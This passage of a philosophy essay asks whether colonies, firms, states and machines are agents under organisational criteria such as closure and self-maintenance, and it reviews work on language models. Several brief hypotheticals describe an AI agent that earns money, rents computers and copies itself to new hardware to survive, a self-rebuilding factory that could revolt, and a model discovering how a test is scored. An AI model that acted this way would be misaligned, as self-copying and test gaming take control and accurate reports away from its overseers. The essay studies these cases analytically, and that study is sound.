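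A firm thus regulates itself well but contains only a small part of the network that sustains it, while the economy around it contains far more of that network but does little to regulate itself. A state with a working government combines the two features better, because it trains its own officials, raises its own revenue and defends its borders. Cummins would welcome this result, since he notes that we easily talk about the intentions of institutions, armies and nation states, and sees no reason to treat all such talk as metaphor.

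Honeybee swarms may also qualify as agents on List and Pettit's account. In 2009, List, Christian Elsholtz and Seeley modelled nest choice and found that swarms choose reliably because scouts pay attention to one another's dances but judge each site for themselves. The number of scouts supporting a site is something like the swarm's representation of it, and the swarm acts on the result, so if the robot with the cylinders is an agent, the swarm seems to be one too.

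### Is the bar for integration set to suit organisms?

The verdicts on colonies and economies depend partly on integration, the degree to which a system's parts depend on one another and are regulated for the whole. A critic could object as follows:

1. Organisms, colonies, species and economies are all integrated to some degree.
2. To count only some of them as agents, organisational theorists must say how much integration is enough.
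3. Their only reason to choose a particular level is that organisms reach it and other systems do not.
4. Therefore, the requirement of integration is a disguised preference for organisms.

We can test the third premise by looking for a threshold of integration that every organism meets and no colony does. One measure of integration is how well the parts survive without the whole. If we press certain sponges through a fine cloth, their cells separate, stay alive, and crawl back together to form new sponges. A flatworm cut into pieces can grow into several flatworms. Canciani and colleagues say that honeybees cannot survive outside their colony. By this measure, a honeybee colony is more integrated than a sponge, so any threshold low enough to include sponges also includes the colony.

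Other measures give different results. The sponge is more integrated than the colony if the measure is whether the parts are physically joined. Energy use again favours the colony, since Canciani and colleagues report that larger insect colonies, like larger organisms, use less energy for their weight. A theorist who picked whichever measure ranked organisms highest in each case would be guilty of biochauvinism. Organisational theorists should instead measure how far a system regulates its parts and exchanges in ways that keep it going, because that is what their own account of agency makes relevant. Physical connection matters only if it affects this regulation.

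The usual reply to the objection is that integration comes in degrees, so no threshold is needed. Canciani and colleagues treat integration this way. In honeybees, several groups regulate the development of the others. In common wasps, this regulation depends largely on the queen, and in *Pheidole* ants the proportion of soldiers seems to depend only on a simple feedback loop. We could then say that a honeybee colony is more of an agent than a wasp colony.

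This reply helps, but it would be too easy if it made everything an agent to some tiny degree. A system may contain more or less of the network that sustains it, but a set of constraints is either closed or not, and regulation also needs a minimum. A reasonable minimum is at least one mechanism that responds to a threat to the system by changing how the system interacts with its surroundings. Flames and species have no such mechanism, but an ant colony that evacuates its nest appears to have one. This minimum does not mention organisms, and it may even exclude some of them at certain stages. If Nuño de la Rosa is right that an early vertebrate embryo cannot yet maintain itself as a whole, the embryo is not yet an agent.

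### The verdicts compared

The table applies four accounts to the same systems. Several entries are inferences from an account's conditions, not its proponents' published judgements. The last column again assumes that an agent must have propositional attitudes and that, as Davidson argues, these require language.

| System | Okasha's minimal concept | Organisational criteria | List and Pettit | Davidson's condition |
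|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee colony | Agent | Probably an agent | Probably an agent | Not an agent |
| Common wasp colony | Agent | Weaker case, because so much depends on the queen | Unclear | Not an agent |
| Species | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Economy without its government | Unclear | Not an agent, despite closure | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Firm | Agent | Borderline, because others produce most of its parts | Agent, if its judgements are coherent | Agent only if the firm itself has beliefs |
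| State | Agent | Plausible candidate | Agent, if its judgements are coherent | Agent only if the state itself has beliefs |

The results in the organisational column do not divide biological systems from non-biological ones. A species consists entirely of living things but fails the criteria, while a state has a reasonable case for meeting them even though laws, buildings and records do much to hold it together. A critic could still say that the criteria favour whatever resembles an organism, since a honeybee colony passes largely because it feeds, repairs and defends itself much as an animal does. But the resemblance is in how these systems work, and the criteria specify which similarities count. To show that this is prejudice, the critic would have to find a system that clearly acts although nothing in it helps to keep it in existence. The best candidate among groups is a prize jury that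 meets for an afternoon, weighs the evidence and makes an award without doing anything to preserve itself.

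## Artificial systems

People make the charge of biochauvinism most often on behalf of machines. A language-model agent can write a program, test it, find the fault and try again. It may seem arbitrary to deny that this is action while granting that a bacterium acts when it swims. Organisational theorists have answered the charge for machines in particular. Their arguments about how engineers build machines at present are much stronger than their arguments about anything a computer could ever do.

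### Language models and the three conditions

A language model is a network of numerical weights that computes how probable each possible next word is, given the preceding text. A program picks a word, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers set the weights by training the network to predict enormous amounts of human writing, and then adjust them so that people rate its answers more highly.

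*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) tests large language models against three conditions for agency that Barandiaran and his colleagues proposed in 2009: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. These conditions predate ChatGPT, so nobody could have chosen them to exclude it, which is relevant to the charge of prejudice.

On their analysis, a language model fails the individuality criterion because its own activity does not produce it or even directly affect it. People build, power and repair the computers, and once training ends, a conversation leaves no trace in the weights. It is also unclear whether the system is the text that passes through the network, the network itself, or the hardware, which works in the same way whatever it is processing.

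A critic could defend the model's individuality by drawing a larger boundary, but the closed network inside that boundary is the company, and the model is one of its parts, as a motor protein is part of a cell. The weights are a constraint on each conversation because they shape it and are unaltered by it, much as an enzyme is a constraint on a reaction. The network closes because customers pay for the conversations, and the money buys electricity and pays the engineers who train the next model.

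Barandiaran and Almendros give two reasons why the model fails the normativity criterion. The first is that its standard comes from outside, since developers choose the measure of error that training reduces. This is unconvincing, because natural selection set the bacterium's standards, and that outside origin does not disqualify the bacterium. The second reason, that the model is not precarious, is convincing. A bacterium that keeps failing to find food dies, whereas a model's weights are unchanged after it gives a thousand wrong answers.

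The model partly meets the criterion of interactional asymmetry. It does nothing until someone prompts it, and its answer then follows in a fixed, though probabilistic, way. But each word it adds changes what it computes next, so Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to something that rolls downhill while rewriting the landscape. They also liken the plain model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs, because the model keeps only the text of a conversation that it feeds back into itself. Developers increase the asymmetry when they turn a model into an agent by giving it files for notes, prompting it to plan and check its own work, connecting it to tools such as a web browser, or having several copies work together.

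### A library that talks

If language models are not agents, we need another way to describe what they do. Barandiaran and Almendros distinguish operations, which someone outside the system defines by their end result, from actions, which the agent itself defines. They use "task" for anything that can be either. A person and a machine can both perform the task of translating a letter, but it is an action only for the person.

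Barandiaran and Almendros call a language model an "interlocutor automaton". It is an automaton because it carries out long series of operations without supervision but does not set its own norms. It is an interlocutor because it converses and because it stands between its users and the mass of human writing it was trained on, like a "library-that-talks". Its answers look purposeful because people with purposes wrote that text, and because further training keeps them within limits that people accept. The philosopher Luciano Floridi had described such systems as "agency without intelligence", but Barandiaran and Almendros think they are better described as collective intelligence without agency.

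They also coin the term "midtended agency" for what happens when a program completes a writer's sentence as she types. She may accept the words as hers although she did not write them. Unlike a notebook, which holds what its owner has already decided to write, the program contributes while she is still forming her intention.

This is a good description of how people use chatbots, but it gives no further reason to deny that they are agents, because the distinction between operations and actions already assumes that an agent must define its own norms. The description also fits less well when a model works for hours with nobody there to converse with it.

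### Present designs and any possible algorithm

Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* for the stronger conclusion that no purely algorithmic system can be an agent, even inside a robot. Several of his claims concern current machines. Their goals come from programmers and users, and none of the current methods involves constraints that produce one another. Computers also keep software separate from hardware, so one machine can run any program. In a cell, by contrast, genes code for the enzymes that read them. These claims still hold, and making models larger does not affect them, since a larger model still does not repair its chips.

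Claims about every possible algorithm need different support. Jaeger cites mathematical arguments by Rosen and others that any simulation of a living system must be incomplete. But he grants that programs, including those whose operations rewrite their own rules, can imitate self-production. And a machine that rebuilt itself would not have to simulate a cell, so it would not matter if simulations of cells were incomplete.

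His other argument concerns relevance. He borrows the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small worlds, in which every problem is well defined, and large worlds, in which information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading. Organisms live in a large world, and Jaeger holds that algorithms cannot:

1. To solve a problem in a large world, a system must first pick out what is relevant.
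2. An algorithm can do this only by searching a well-defined set of possibilities.
3. To define that set, something must already have picked out what is relevant.
4. Therefore, no algorithm can work out from scratch what is relevant.

The conclusion may be right, but organisms do not start from scratch either. Jaeger explains that a bacterium can distinguish food from poison because it has evolved mechanisms to do so. If evolution can give a bacterium a starting point, training could give one to a machine. Jaeger would reply that nothing is relevant *to* the machine, because it is not trying to stay alive. That may be true, but it is the familiar argument about having something at stake, and the regress does not strengthen it.

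It is also not clear that programs are confined to small worlds. Jaeger says that nothing in an algorithm's world is obscure to it, which is roughly true of a chess program. But a program that reads someone's emails to find out what she wants for her birthday receives its input in a fixed format that does not reveal what she wants. A bacterium's input is limited too, since its receptors respond to only some of the chemicals around it.

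An algorithm is an abstract procedure, so it does not act, just as a genome printed in a book does not act. Whether a physical machine that runs the algorithm can act is a separate question, and Jaeger does not entirely rule it out. He writes that an algorithm could overcome its limits if it generated its own hardware according to its own goals. This would take far more flexible materials than we have, and he expects that any artificial general intelligence will come from a biology laboratory.

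### Does the material matter after all?

Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, also doubt that machines will become agents. They accept closure of constraints and hold that only cells can express minimal agency. Viruses lack it because they can do nothing without a host cell, and ecosystems lack it although they contain agents. They argue that a machine could not maintain or reproduce itself or make its own hardware, and that it would be unclear whether the machine or its creator judged its success. These reasons are organisational, and they would no longer apply if a machine did these things.

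Soto and Sonnenschein add that organisms are historical, because each comes from an earlier organism, whereas flames appear spontaneously. But if agency required descent from an earlier organism, the first cell on Earth would not have been an agent, even if it fed and repaired itself.

They also suggest that agency is "inevitably inseparable" from its natural material. They point out that we can make a hammer out of various materials but cannot separate what DNA, proteins and membranes do from what they are. This shows at most that an organism's functions depend on its own materials, not that other materials could never support agency. Someone who denied agency to a self-maintaining cell of silicon compounds on this ground would be privileging a substance and could fairly be charged with biochauvinism.

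### Learned goals and graded agency

Other philosophers drop self-maintenance as a criterion and ask how a system gets its goals. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that some machines are already agents because of how developers trained them. In supervised learning, developers correct each output towards a right answer. A program may learn to label photographs this way, and its label for one photograph has no effect on which photograph it receives next. In reinforcement learning, the program receives rewards that depend on what its outputs bring about. A program that learns a board game this way may give up a piece now for a better position later.

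Both programs meet Dretske's criteria for agency, since both learn to respond selectively to their inputs. But Butlin counts only reinforcement learners as agents, because they exploit the effects of their outputs on later inputs. Butlin (2023) adds that reinforcement learners that use a model of their surroundings to look ahead may even act for reasons. By Butlin's test for agency, a language model that has only learned to predict text is probably not an agent, but one that has also learned by reinforcement to complete multi-step tasks might be.

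The program sacrifices the piece because of past rewards, as Dretske's rat presses the lever, whereas a thermostat switches because someone wired it to. An organisational theorist will answer that the rewards do not benefit the program. Its designers could have rewarded losing, and it would have learned to lose and lasted just as long. A bacterium that reliably swam away from food, by contrast, would starve. Butlin therefore explains how a machine can have goals but not how it could have a stake in reaching them.

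*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) departs further from the organisational view. It defines an agent as something that can model what would happen if it acted in different ways, and it explicitly allows for artificial agents. A program that plans could meet this definition, while a bacterium might well fail it.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, take three criteria for basic agency from Floridi and J. W. Sanders: a system must interact with its environment, act without constant direction, and change its behaviour through experience. They hold that bacteria have basic agency without consciousness, so they leave open that future machines could too. But they deny that present machines have basic agency, because these machines pursue preset objectives and cannot adapt to new contexts.

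The objection about preset objectives would also count against bacteria. Whether a machine can adapt depends on its design. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) describes AdA, a system trained on such varied tasks that it learned to pick up new ones from a few examples. Formosa and his co-authors also require embodied engagement with an environment, which a chatbot lacks but a robot might have.

*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) argues that preset goals don't rule out agency as long as the system can develop new goals while pursuing them. Some octopuses, for example, have learned that it helps to hunt alongside fish, and they may then look for fish to join on their next hunt.

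*Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) proposes an account that allows detailed comparisons between artificial systems instead of asking for a single verdict. A theorist could then treat self-maintenance as one respect in which systems differ, and say that a planning program has more agency than a bacterium in some respects and less in others. But this would not satisfy someone who thinks self-maintenance is necessary for any agency.

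Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, reject the idea that a model can have more or less agency. They argue that agency is a status people attribute to one another and to things, and that companies may gain from attributing it to their products, because blame for harm then shifts away from the company. This is a useful warning about motives, but as a theory of agency it faces the regress that Barandiaran and colleagues raised about observers, because attributing a status is something agents do.

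### Longer tasks

Some limits that critics described in 2023 and 2024 have not lasted. Barandiaran and Almendros reported that language models were poor at complex planning and scored far below people on tests of agents. They warned that errors accumulate when no person is involved, so a system with 98% accuracy might bake a cake with eggshells in it. If a system gets each step right 98% of the time and never repairs a mistake, its chance of completing *n* steps without error is 0.98ⁿ, which falls below half at 35 steps.

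METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. These figures do not show how long a model runs unaided. Still, a task that takes a person many hours usually has far more than 35 steps, so these models must make fewer errors per step or repair some of them.

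Jaeger expected AI to remain confined to "the symbolic realm", with people mediating its effects on the world. That looks doubtful once developers connect a model to tools, because a program that can run code and use online services can change things without a person carrying out each step. Such a program might also adopt a goal that nobody gave it, such as finding out how a test is scored while taking it. This would resemble the octopus's search for fish, but the discovery would do nothing to maintain the program or its hardware.

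METR's results strengthen the parity charge, because machines now resemble people in more of the ways by which we normally recognise agents, but they do not show that machines meet the organisational conditions. A model that can complete tasks that take a programmer 16 hours does no more to maintain its hardware than one that can only complete four-minute tasks. Barandiaran and Almendros asked whether a system could complete long tasks automatically without genuine agency. If their conditions are right, it increasingly seems that one can, though a critic will take the same results as evidence that the conditions are wrong. Defenders of the conditions would be unwise to rely on tasks that so far only self-maintaining systems can do, since machines are becoming able to do more of them.

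### What would a machine need?

We can restate the organisational conditions as requirements that an engineer could check:

- The machine makes or rebuilds the parts that do its work, including its computers, before the existing ones fail.
- These parts would wear out if the machine stopped its activity, and outside maintenance would not save them.
- The machine detects threats to its own upkeep and changes its dealings with its surroundings in response.

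A hypothetical factory in a desert turns sand, ore and sunlight into solar panels, computer chips and robots. The robots repair the factory and build its replacement parts. When a dust storm cuts the power, the factory suspends less urgent work and sends robots to clean the panels. It meets all three requirements, whatever its programmers intended it to produce. Barandiaran and Almendros think that an agent can make other people's norms its own, so on their view the factory could take orders and still be an agent. They add that such a system could revolt, and that the lack of autonomy in language models might be an intended safety feature.

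In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini (2025) proposes regulating such machines. These "biodigital agents" would draw energy from their surroundings, maintain themselves and produce their own replacements. Like zebra mussels, they could spread and cause great harm without being intelligent. Hossaini recommends engineering standards that stop machines from gathering energy directly from the environment, and energy audits to detect any agents that have emerged on the internet. Gathering energy is not enough for agency, since a solar-powered calculator does it too, but it is easier to monitor than self-maintenance.

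A harder case is a language-model agent that earns money online and uses it to rent computers. When its balance runs low, it looks for more work, and it copies itself to a new computer before losing the old one. Unlike a simulated cell, it acts to preserve the physical record it depends on. Jaeger might object that the program need not spend energy to persist, because anyone could store it and reload it later. But some bacteria survive for years as dormant spores and are still agents when they are active.

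The better objection is that the program depends on people to make its computers and generate its power. But a firm also depends on others for most of its parts, so if a firm is a borderline case, this program should be one too. A theorist who hesitated over the firm but immediately dismissed the program would be applying the criteria unequally.

The table gives the verdicts that seem to follow from the conditions.

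| Machine | Does it rebuild its own parts? | Does it act to secure its upkeep? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | No | No | Not an agent |
| Language-model agent that completes tasks for users | No | No | Not an agent |
| Robot that recharges itself and fits spare parts made by people | It replaces them but does not make them | Yes | Borderline |
| Program that earns money to rent computers | It copies its program but does not make the hardware | Yes | Borderline |
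| Self-rebuilding factory | Yes | Yes | Agent |

### Would defenders accept it?

The factory is a good test of whether defenders mean what they say about process. Barandiaran and Almendros would probably accept it, since they see "no reason to preclude" new forms of agency in artificial devices and say that what counts is how processes are organised. Di Paolo and Thompson exclude computers only as they typically work, so they should accept it too. Hossaini would also accept it, but would want it banned.

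Jaeger's position is less clear. He thinks that a self-making machine would need a design without any strict separation between software and hardware, and the factory's computers could still keep the two separate even though the factory makes its own hardware. Closure and precariousness do not require such a design. The factory's programs control the robots that build the chips that run the programs, so software and hardware help to produce each other even though an engineer could tell them apart. Cells do not fuse the two completely either, since a virus reproduces by getting a cell to carry out instructions from outside. If Jaeger still refused to call the factory an agent, he would need to explain why separable software prevents a machine from acting when it does not prevent the machine from maintaining itself.

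Soto and Sonnenschein could accept the factory only if they gave up their claim that agency is inseparable from its natural material. But they call artificial agency unlikely rather than impossible, which fits their organisational reasons better than it fits that claim.

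## What the criteria are for: explanation and moral standing

Suppose the self-rebuilding factory in the desert is an agent and an ordinary chatbot is not. Calling the factory an agent might help us explain what it does, or it might give us a moral reason not to switch it off. A criterion can suit one purpose and not another. A fisheries inspector can sensibly count whales with fish, because both get caught in nets, but a zoologist who did the same would make mistakes about how whales breathe. So we need to know what the organisational criteria are being used for before we call them arbitrary.

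### Two requirements for a science of agency

Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* sets two requirements that an account of agency must meet to have a place in science. It must show where agents fit among physical causes, without using words such as "goal" in the description, so that agents are not mysterious. Fulda calls this causal location. The account must also show that agency explains something that a description of the causes leaves out, since agents would otherwise be superfluous. He calls this explanatory indispensability.

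Indispensability depends on what is special about explaining something by a goal. When a cheetah chasing a gazelle turns left, nerve signals and muscle contractions cause the turn. But if the gazelle had gone right, the cheetah would have gone right too. Let *S* be an animal, *m* what it does, and *g* its goal. To say that *S* does *m* in order to reach *g* is to claim that, other things being equal:

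- if reaching *g* had required a different movement, *S* would have made that movement instead of *m*;
- if *S* had had a different goal, it would have done whatever that goal required.

We can't learn either of these things from a list of the events that caused this left turn. The goal also sets a standard, since turning right would have been a mistake. An amoeba hunting smaller creatures fits the same pattern, although it has no nerves or muscles.

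Fulda thinks the organisational account meets the requirement of causal location, because it describes closed sets of constraints, and the regulation that maintains them, in terms a physicist could accept. But he argues that, as a result, it fails to meet the requirement of indispensability. Organisational theorists identify an organism's goal with the continued existence of its organisation, which its own activities bring about. In Fulda's view, this makes the goal just another effect of those activities.

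His first objection is that contributing to survival differs from being a means to an end. A bacterium's path may be enough to keep it alive without being necessary, so we cannot infer from the path's having helped what the bacterium would have done if something had blocked its way. His second is that organisms can miss many of their goals without dying. An animal that fails to catch an insect, or to cool itself slightly, usually survives, so if its only norm is to do what it must to exist, it has not failed at anything.

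These objections work well against closure alone, but less well against Di Paolo's version, which adds adaptivity. An adaptive system changes its behaviour as it nears its limits, so the account implies something about what the system would have done in other conditions. A missed insect also leaves the animal a little nearer to starvation, which Di Paolo can count as a small failure.

Fulda suggests that defenders could also reply by accepting that they have made goals a kind of cause, while denying that this reduces organisms to mere mechanisms. They might add that no scientific analysis can satisfy every demand. Defenders also distrust accounts that stop at behaviour. Leonardo Bich and his colleagues wrote in 2016 that theorists should study how a system counters a disturbance, not just whether it does. The philosopher Daniel Nicholson argued in 2013 that behaviour is good evidence of purpose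 but cannot define it.

### Is agency like viscosity?

The ecological account, which the philosopher Denis Walsh and Fulda have developed, has the opposite strengths. It defines an agent by its goals, its repertoire of possible responses, and the opportunities and dangers that its surroundings offer it, but leaves out how the organism works internally. Nahas (2025) assesses the two accounts similarly in *Organisms as Agents*. The organisational account gives purpose a physical basis but is less informative about what purposes explain, while the ecological account is much more informative about that but risks leaving it unclear which systems it covers.

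Fulda proposes to combine the ecological account, which defines agency, with closure of constraints, which explains how organisms manage to have it. Fulda argues that agency is like viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flowing. Honey, water and milk are all viscous, although they consist of different molecules, and a theory of the molecules explains how each fluid comes to be viscous without defining viscosity. Oxygen is different, because having eight protons is what makes an atom oxygen.

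If closure is only one way of being an agent, a machine without closure might be an agent in another way. But Fulda also wants to exclude thermostats and guided missiles, because their goals come from their designers. He says the goals of a bacterium such as *E. coli* are its own because they belong to its way of dealing with its surroundings, not because they are physically inside it. He accepts that there will be borderline cases. The robot that follows the same swimming rule as *E. coli* will find sugar from many starting points, even if it is knocked off course. It seems to be a borderline case unless we ask, as organisational theorists do, what reaching the sugar does for it.

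### Does biology need agents?

Some philosophers of biology doubt that agency explains anything in organisms without minds. Biologists already use mechanisms to explain how a process works, and natural selection to explain why it tends to benefit the organism. When a wound heals, chemical signals set off clotting, inflammation and the growth of new tissue. Selection has refined these steps because animals that healed well left more offspring. Adding that the animal is an agent with the goal of healing gives an experimenter nothing new to measure and doesn't help predict when healing will go wrong.

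These sceptics also argue that behaviour cannot show which goal an organism has. The usual test is whether a system reaches the same end from different starting points and despite disturbances. Animals reach death this way too, but nobody thinks death is their goal. Male antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, mate so frantically in the breeding season that they bleed internally and soon die, while males kept away from females live longer. The sceptics say we can tell whether this behaviour is adaptive only by asking whether such males leave more offspring. The case is especially awkward for organisational theorists, because the males are destroying the organisation that these theorists take to be their goal.

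Sceptics accept that a cell's parts keep one another going, and that this is worth studying. They object that organisational theorists define agency by such facts, which can all be explained without the concept of agency. Rosen, for example, worked out his version of closure without calling anything an agent.

Fulda would answer that if we explain only how proteins moved a bacterium up a gradient, its arrival at the glucose is just one more effect, and we leave out that it would have got there by another route if it had needed to. However, a biologist who understands the receptors and flagella well enough can work out what the bacterium would do if the glucose were somewhere else. Goals may still be the best way to describe what cheetahs, amoebae and white blood cells have in common when they chase things, since their machinery is so different. But that is a reason to talk about goals wherever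 the pattern occurs, including in machines, not only in systems that maintain themselves.

Defenders of organisational criteria have a better reply about natural selection, which is that it explains how bacteria came to have their receptors but does not keep the receptors in repair. A living bacterium and one that has just burst have the same evolutionary history, but only the living one has parts that maintain one another. This difference also supports predictions. A starved bacterium's feeding machinery will eventually decay, whereas the robot's motor will still be sound when its battery is flat.

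The sceptics can accept all of this and replace "agent" with "closed, precarious system that regulates its exchanges". The longer name would be less convenient, but they would lose no explanation. The case for using the criteria in biology therefore rests on the value of closure, precariousness and adaptivity as concepts, whatever we call the systems that have them. A biologist who reserves the word "agent" for these systems, and means nothing more by it, is not prejudiced against machines. But it is a mistake to treat the label as proof that a machine doesn't really do anything.

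### Control without self-maintenance

Babcock and McShea offer an account of agency that starts with goals and does not require self-maintenance. On their view, a thing pursues a goal when something larger that surrounds it, which they call a field, guides it towards that goal. For example, a dung beetle leaves a dung pile in a straight line, guided by polarised light in the sky. When researchers fitted beetles with shields that hid the sky, the beetles could not find their way. Gravity is the field that guides a rock falling down a well, so the rock also has a goal, in a very weak sense.

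Agency is self-direction, which requires both the field and what it guides to be inside the same system. A swimmer whom a current drags out to sea is under outside control. When a swimmer goes out to escape noisy children, her own wants control her movement. Babcock and McShea think of these wants as large patterns of brain activity that direct smaller centres, which in turn direct her muscles. By control they mean that changes in one thing reliably show up as changes in another, so someone who throws dice determines how they land but does not control it. Babcock and McShea therefore think that agents could exist even if strict laws determined everything that happens.

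This theory does not favour living things. A hurricane has a little agency because its overall rotation shapes the eye and the wall of cloud around it. More surprisingly, a bacterium in a food gradient has less agency than one with no gradient to follow, because the gradient takes over some of the control, and a beetle that cannot see the sky has more agency than one that can. Babcock and McShea accept these results. They think that a bacterium with nothing to guide it is fully an agent but eventually starves, and that organisms do best with a moderate amount of agency.

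An organisational theorist would rank the two bacteria the other way round, because the one in the gradient is regulating its exchanges with its surroundings while the other is only wandering. Being free from outside guidance seems different from guiding oneself, and the difference matters most when we want to know why an organism is doing well or badly.

Sceptics about biological agency object to accounts on which it comes in degrees. They argue that the wingless dinosaurs from which birds descended could not fly even slightly, and that saying they could would not help to explain how flight evolved. But this shows only that some abilities have no lesser form. Agency does have one on Babcock and McShea's definition, and the hurricane has a small degree of the agency that the beetle has.

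They have more difficulty with boundaries. Their theory depends on whether a field is inside or outside the system, and they admit that this can be unclear, as with an ant and its colony. Closure of constraints offers a way to draw the boundary, and they see no conflict between it and their theory. They could therefore borrow the organisational account of what an individual is without accepting that only self-maintaining individuals act.

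### Can a self-maintaining system change or cooperate?

Kant held that we cannot study an organism without judging that its parts serve the whole, but he treated this judgement as a guide for research, not as a law that explains the organism. Virenque and Mossio instead hold that closure makes purpose an ordinary scientific fact. Moss (2024) thinks this causes two problems.

The first is change, because adaptation, like development, can require an organism to give up the organisation it is supposed to maintain. Virenque and Mossio answer that the organism preserves a more fundamental identity, and note that "autonomy" originally meant giving oneself norms. Moss objects that the history of a word cannot supply the missing mechanism. Defenders can answer, as Bich and Skillings do about tadpoles, that closure persists even when the particular constraints change. But this makes the goal very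 general, since many organisations would be closed, and defenders still have to explain why the organism changes to one rather than another.

Moss also objects that an agent whose only goal is self-maintenance is always "looking out for number one", whereas cells often cooperate. He cites 2023 research in which bacteria responded to changes in their environment by forming multicellular clusters. He suggests that norms might have begun with cooperation, and finds early signs of cooperation even in the ordered structures that water forms where it meets air. This is far more speculative than closure, and it is unclear what water could succeed or fail at.

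Organisational theorists can easily explain cooperation that helps each cell to survive, but they have difficulty with organisms that act at their own expense, such as spawning salmon and worker bees. Some defenders agree that they need a broader theory. In 2020, Bich, Barandiaran and three colleagues began a project called "Outonomy", which aimed to extend the idea of autonomy beyond the individual.

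### From self-maintenance to moral consideration

"Autonomy" also has a moral meaning, and Moss points out how different it is. For Kant, autonomous beings act on principles that they could will for every rational being, and so may not treat one another merely as means. A bacterium that uses everything around it to keep itself going is almost the opposite. We cannot argue from biological autonomy to moral respect just because the two share a word. A more serious argument relies on the idea that a system can have a good of its own:

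1. A self-maintaining agent regulates what it does according to what sustains or threatens it.
2. Some things are therefore good or bad for the agent itself, whatever anyone else wants from it.
3. Anything with a good of its own deserves moral consideration for its own sake.
4. Therefore, every self-maintaining agent deserves moral consideration.

Biocentrists hold that all living things deserve such consideration. In *Respect for Nature* (1986), the philosopher Paul Taylor called each organism a "teleological center of life", meaning that its activities tend to preserve it and promote its good. Drought is bad for a tree even if the tree feels nothing. But Taylor did not think the third premise was true by definition, since we can know what would benefit a tree without feeling obliged to provide it. He argued instead that respect for living things fits a view of the world in which humans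 are one species among others and not superior to the rest. He also allowed that future computers might have a good of their own, so his view was not simply a preference for living matter.

A recent proposal in environmental ethics applies enactivism to a familiar conflict. When an invasive species threatens an ecosystem, people who value the ecosystem may want to cull the animals, while others object because they value each animal. On the enactivist view, value arises from interactions between organisms and their surroundings, rather than belonging permanently to the individual or the whole, so we should look for a response that suits the case, such as changing the habitat, moving the animals or relying on natural predators. This may be sensible advice, but predators kill animals too, and we still need to know how much each animal's life counts against the ecosystem. The enactivist account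 of agency adds candidates for moral concern, perhaps including a coral reef as well as the creatures that live in it, but it does not explain why we should be concerned about them.

### Do toasters have a good of their own?

Biocentrists usually hold that plants have moral standing and artifacts such as toasters do not. John Basl and Ronald Sandler argue in *The Good of Non-Sentient Entities* (2013) that this distinction is hard to defend. If a plant has no feelings, something else must explain why it has a good, and they think the best explanation is natural selection. Roots are for absorbing water because ancestral plants whose roots absorbed water did better. Whatever helps the plant's parts do what they are for is then good for the plant. But people also select parts for what they do. A toaster has a heating element because its designers wanted something that browns bread. If a history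 of selection gives the plant a good, it seems to give the toaster one too, so rust would be bad for the toaster.

A biocentrist could reply that the toaster's purposes belong to its designers. Synthetic organisms, Basl and Sandler's main topic, make this reply difficult. If a laboratory built a bacterium to clean up oil, and it matched a natural bacterium molecule for molecule, it would be strange for only the natural one to have a good. Basl and Sandler conclude that synthetic organisms have a good of their own, and accept that ordinary artefacts do too. In *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019), Basl uses this result against biocentrism, arguing that because we have no duties to toasters, having a good of this kind cannot be enough for moral consideration.

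Organisational criteria block the step from plants to toasters. They base a system's good on what it does to keep itself going, rather than on how its parts were chosen. The synthetic bacterium meets them, whoever built it and for whatever reason, but a toaster doesn't, because making toast does nothing to maintain it. Nahas blocks the step differently, by arguing that an artefact has a function only because it contributes to some agent's goal. The toaster's function would then depend on people, and so presumably would anything we call its good.

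However, organisational criteria do not exclude artefacts as such. The factory in the desert would have a good of its own, and a state might have one separate from the good of its citizens. Biocentrists who care specifically about life may dislike this result, but it makes the criteria less open to the charge of biochauvinism.

Basl and Sandler could also object that self-maintenance is the wrong account of an organism's good. Salmon that die after spawning and male antechinuses that die after mating do what selection shaped them to do, and it seems odd to say that they are simply failing. But it also seems odd to say that bleeding to death is good for the antechinus. Selection favours what spreads an animal's traits, which does not always benefit the animal, so neither the self-maintenance theory nor the selection theory handles these cases well.

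### Feeling, planning and caring

Peter Singer would reject the whole approach. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), he argues that a being has interests only if it can suffer or enjoy things. A stone has no interest in not being kicked along the road, because nothing we do to it could affect its welfare. On this view, called sentientism, plants have no interests either, so drought does not matter to a plant even though it needs water to survive.

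Formosa and colleagues similarly hold that only conscious beings can be moral patients, meaning beings whose treatment matters for their own sake. A bear is conscious but not a moral agent, because we do not hold it responsible for stealing food. They suggest that a future machine might have a limited form of moral agency but no consciousness, so it could have duties to others without anyone having duties to it.

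Organisational theorists might reply that feeling developed in creatures that had to keep themselves alive, and perhaps depends on having something at stake. Even if they are right, self-maintenance would be evidence of feeling and not a separate reason for moral consideration. It would also be weak evidence on its own, since bacteria maintain themselves and probably feel nothing.

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* considers another possible basis for moral standing, robust agency, which involves more sophisticated abilities such as planning and reasoning about one's goals. If a being can pursue plans, it might be wrong to frustrate them even if the being feels nothing. But these abilities are separate from self-maintenance, since a bacterium maintains itself without making plans and a program could plan without maintaining itself. Someone may well be using "agent" in two senses, then, if they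 argue that agents deserve consideration, that only self-maintaining systems are agents, and that we therefore owe the program nothing.

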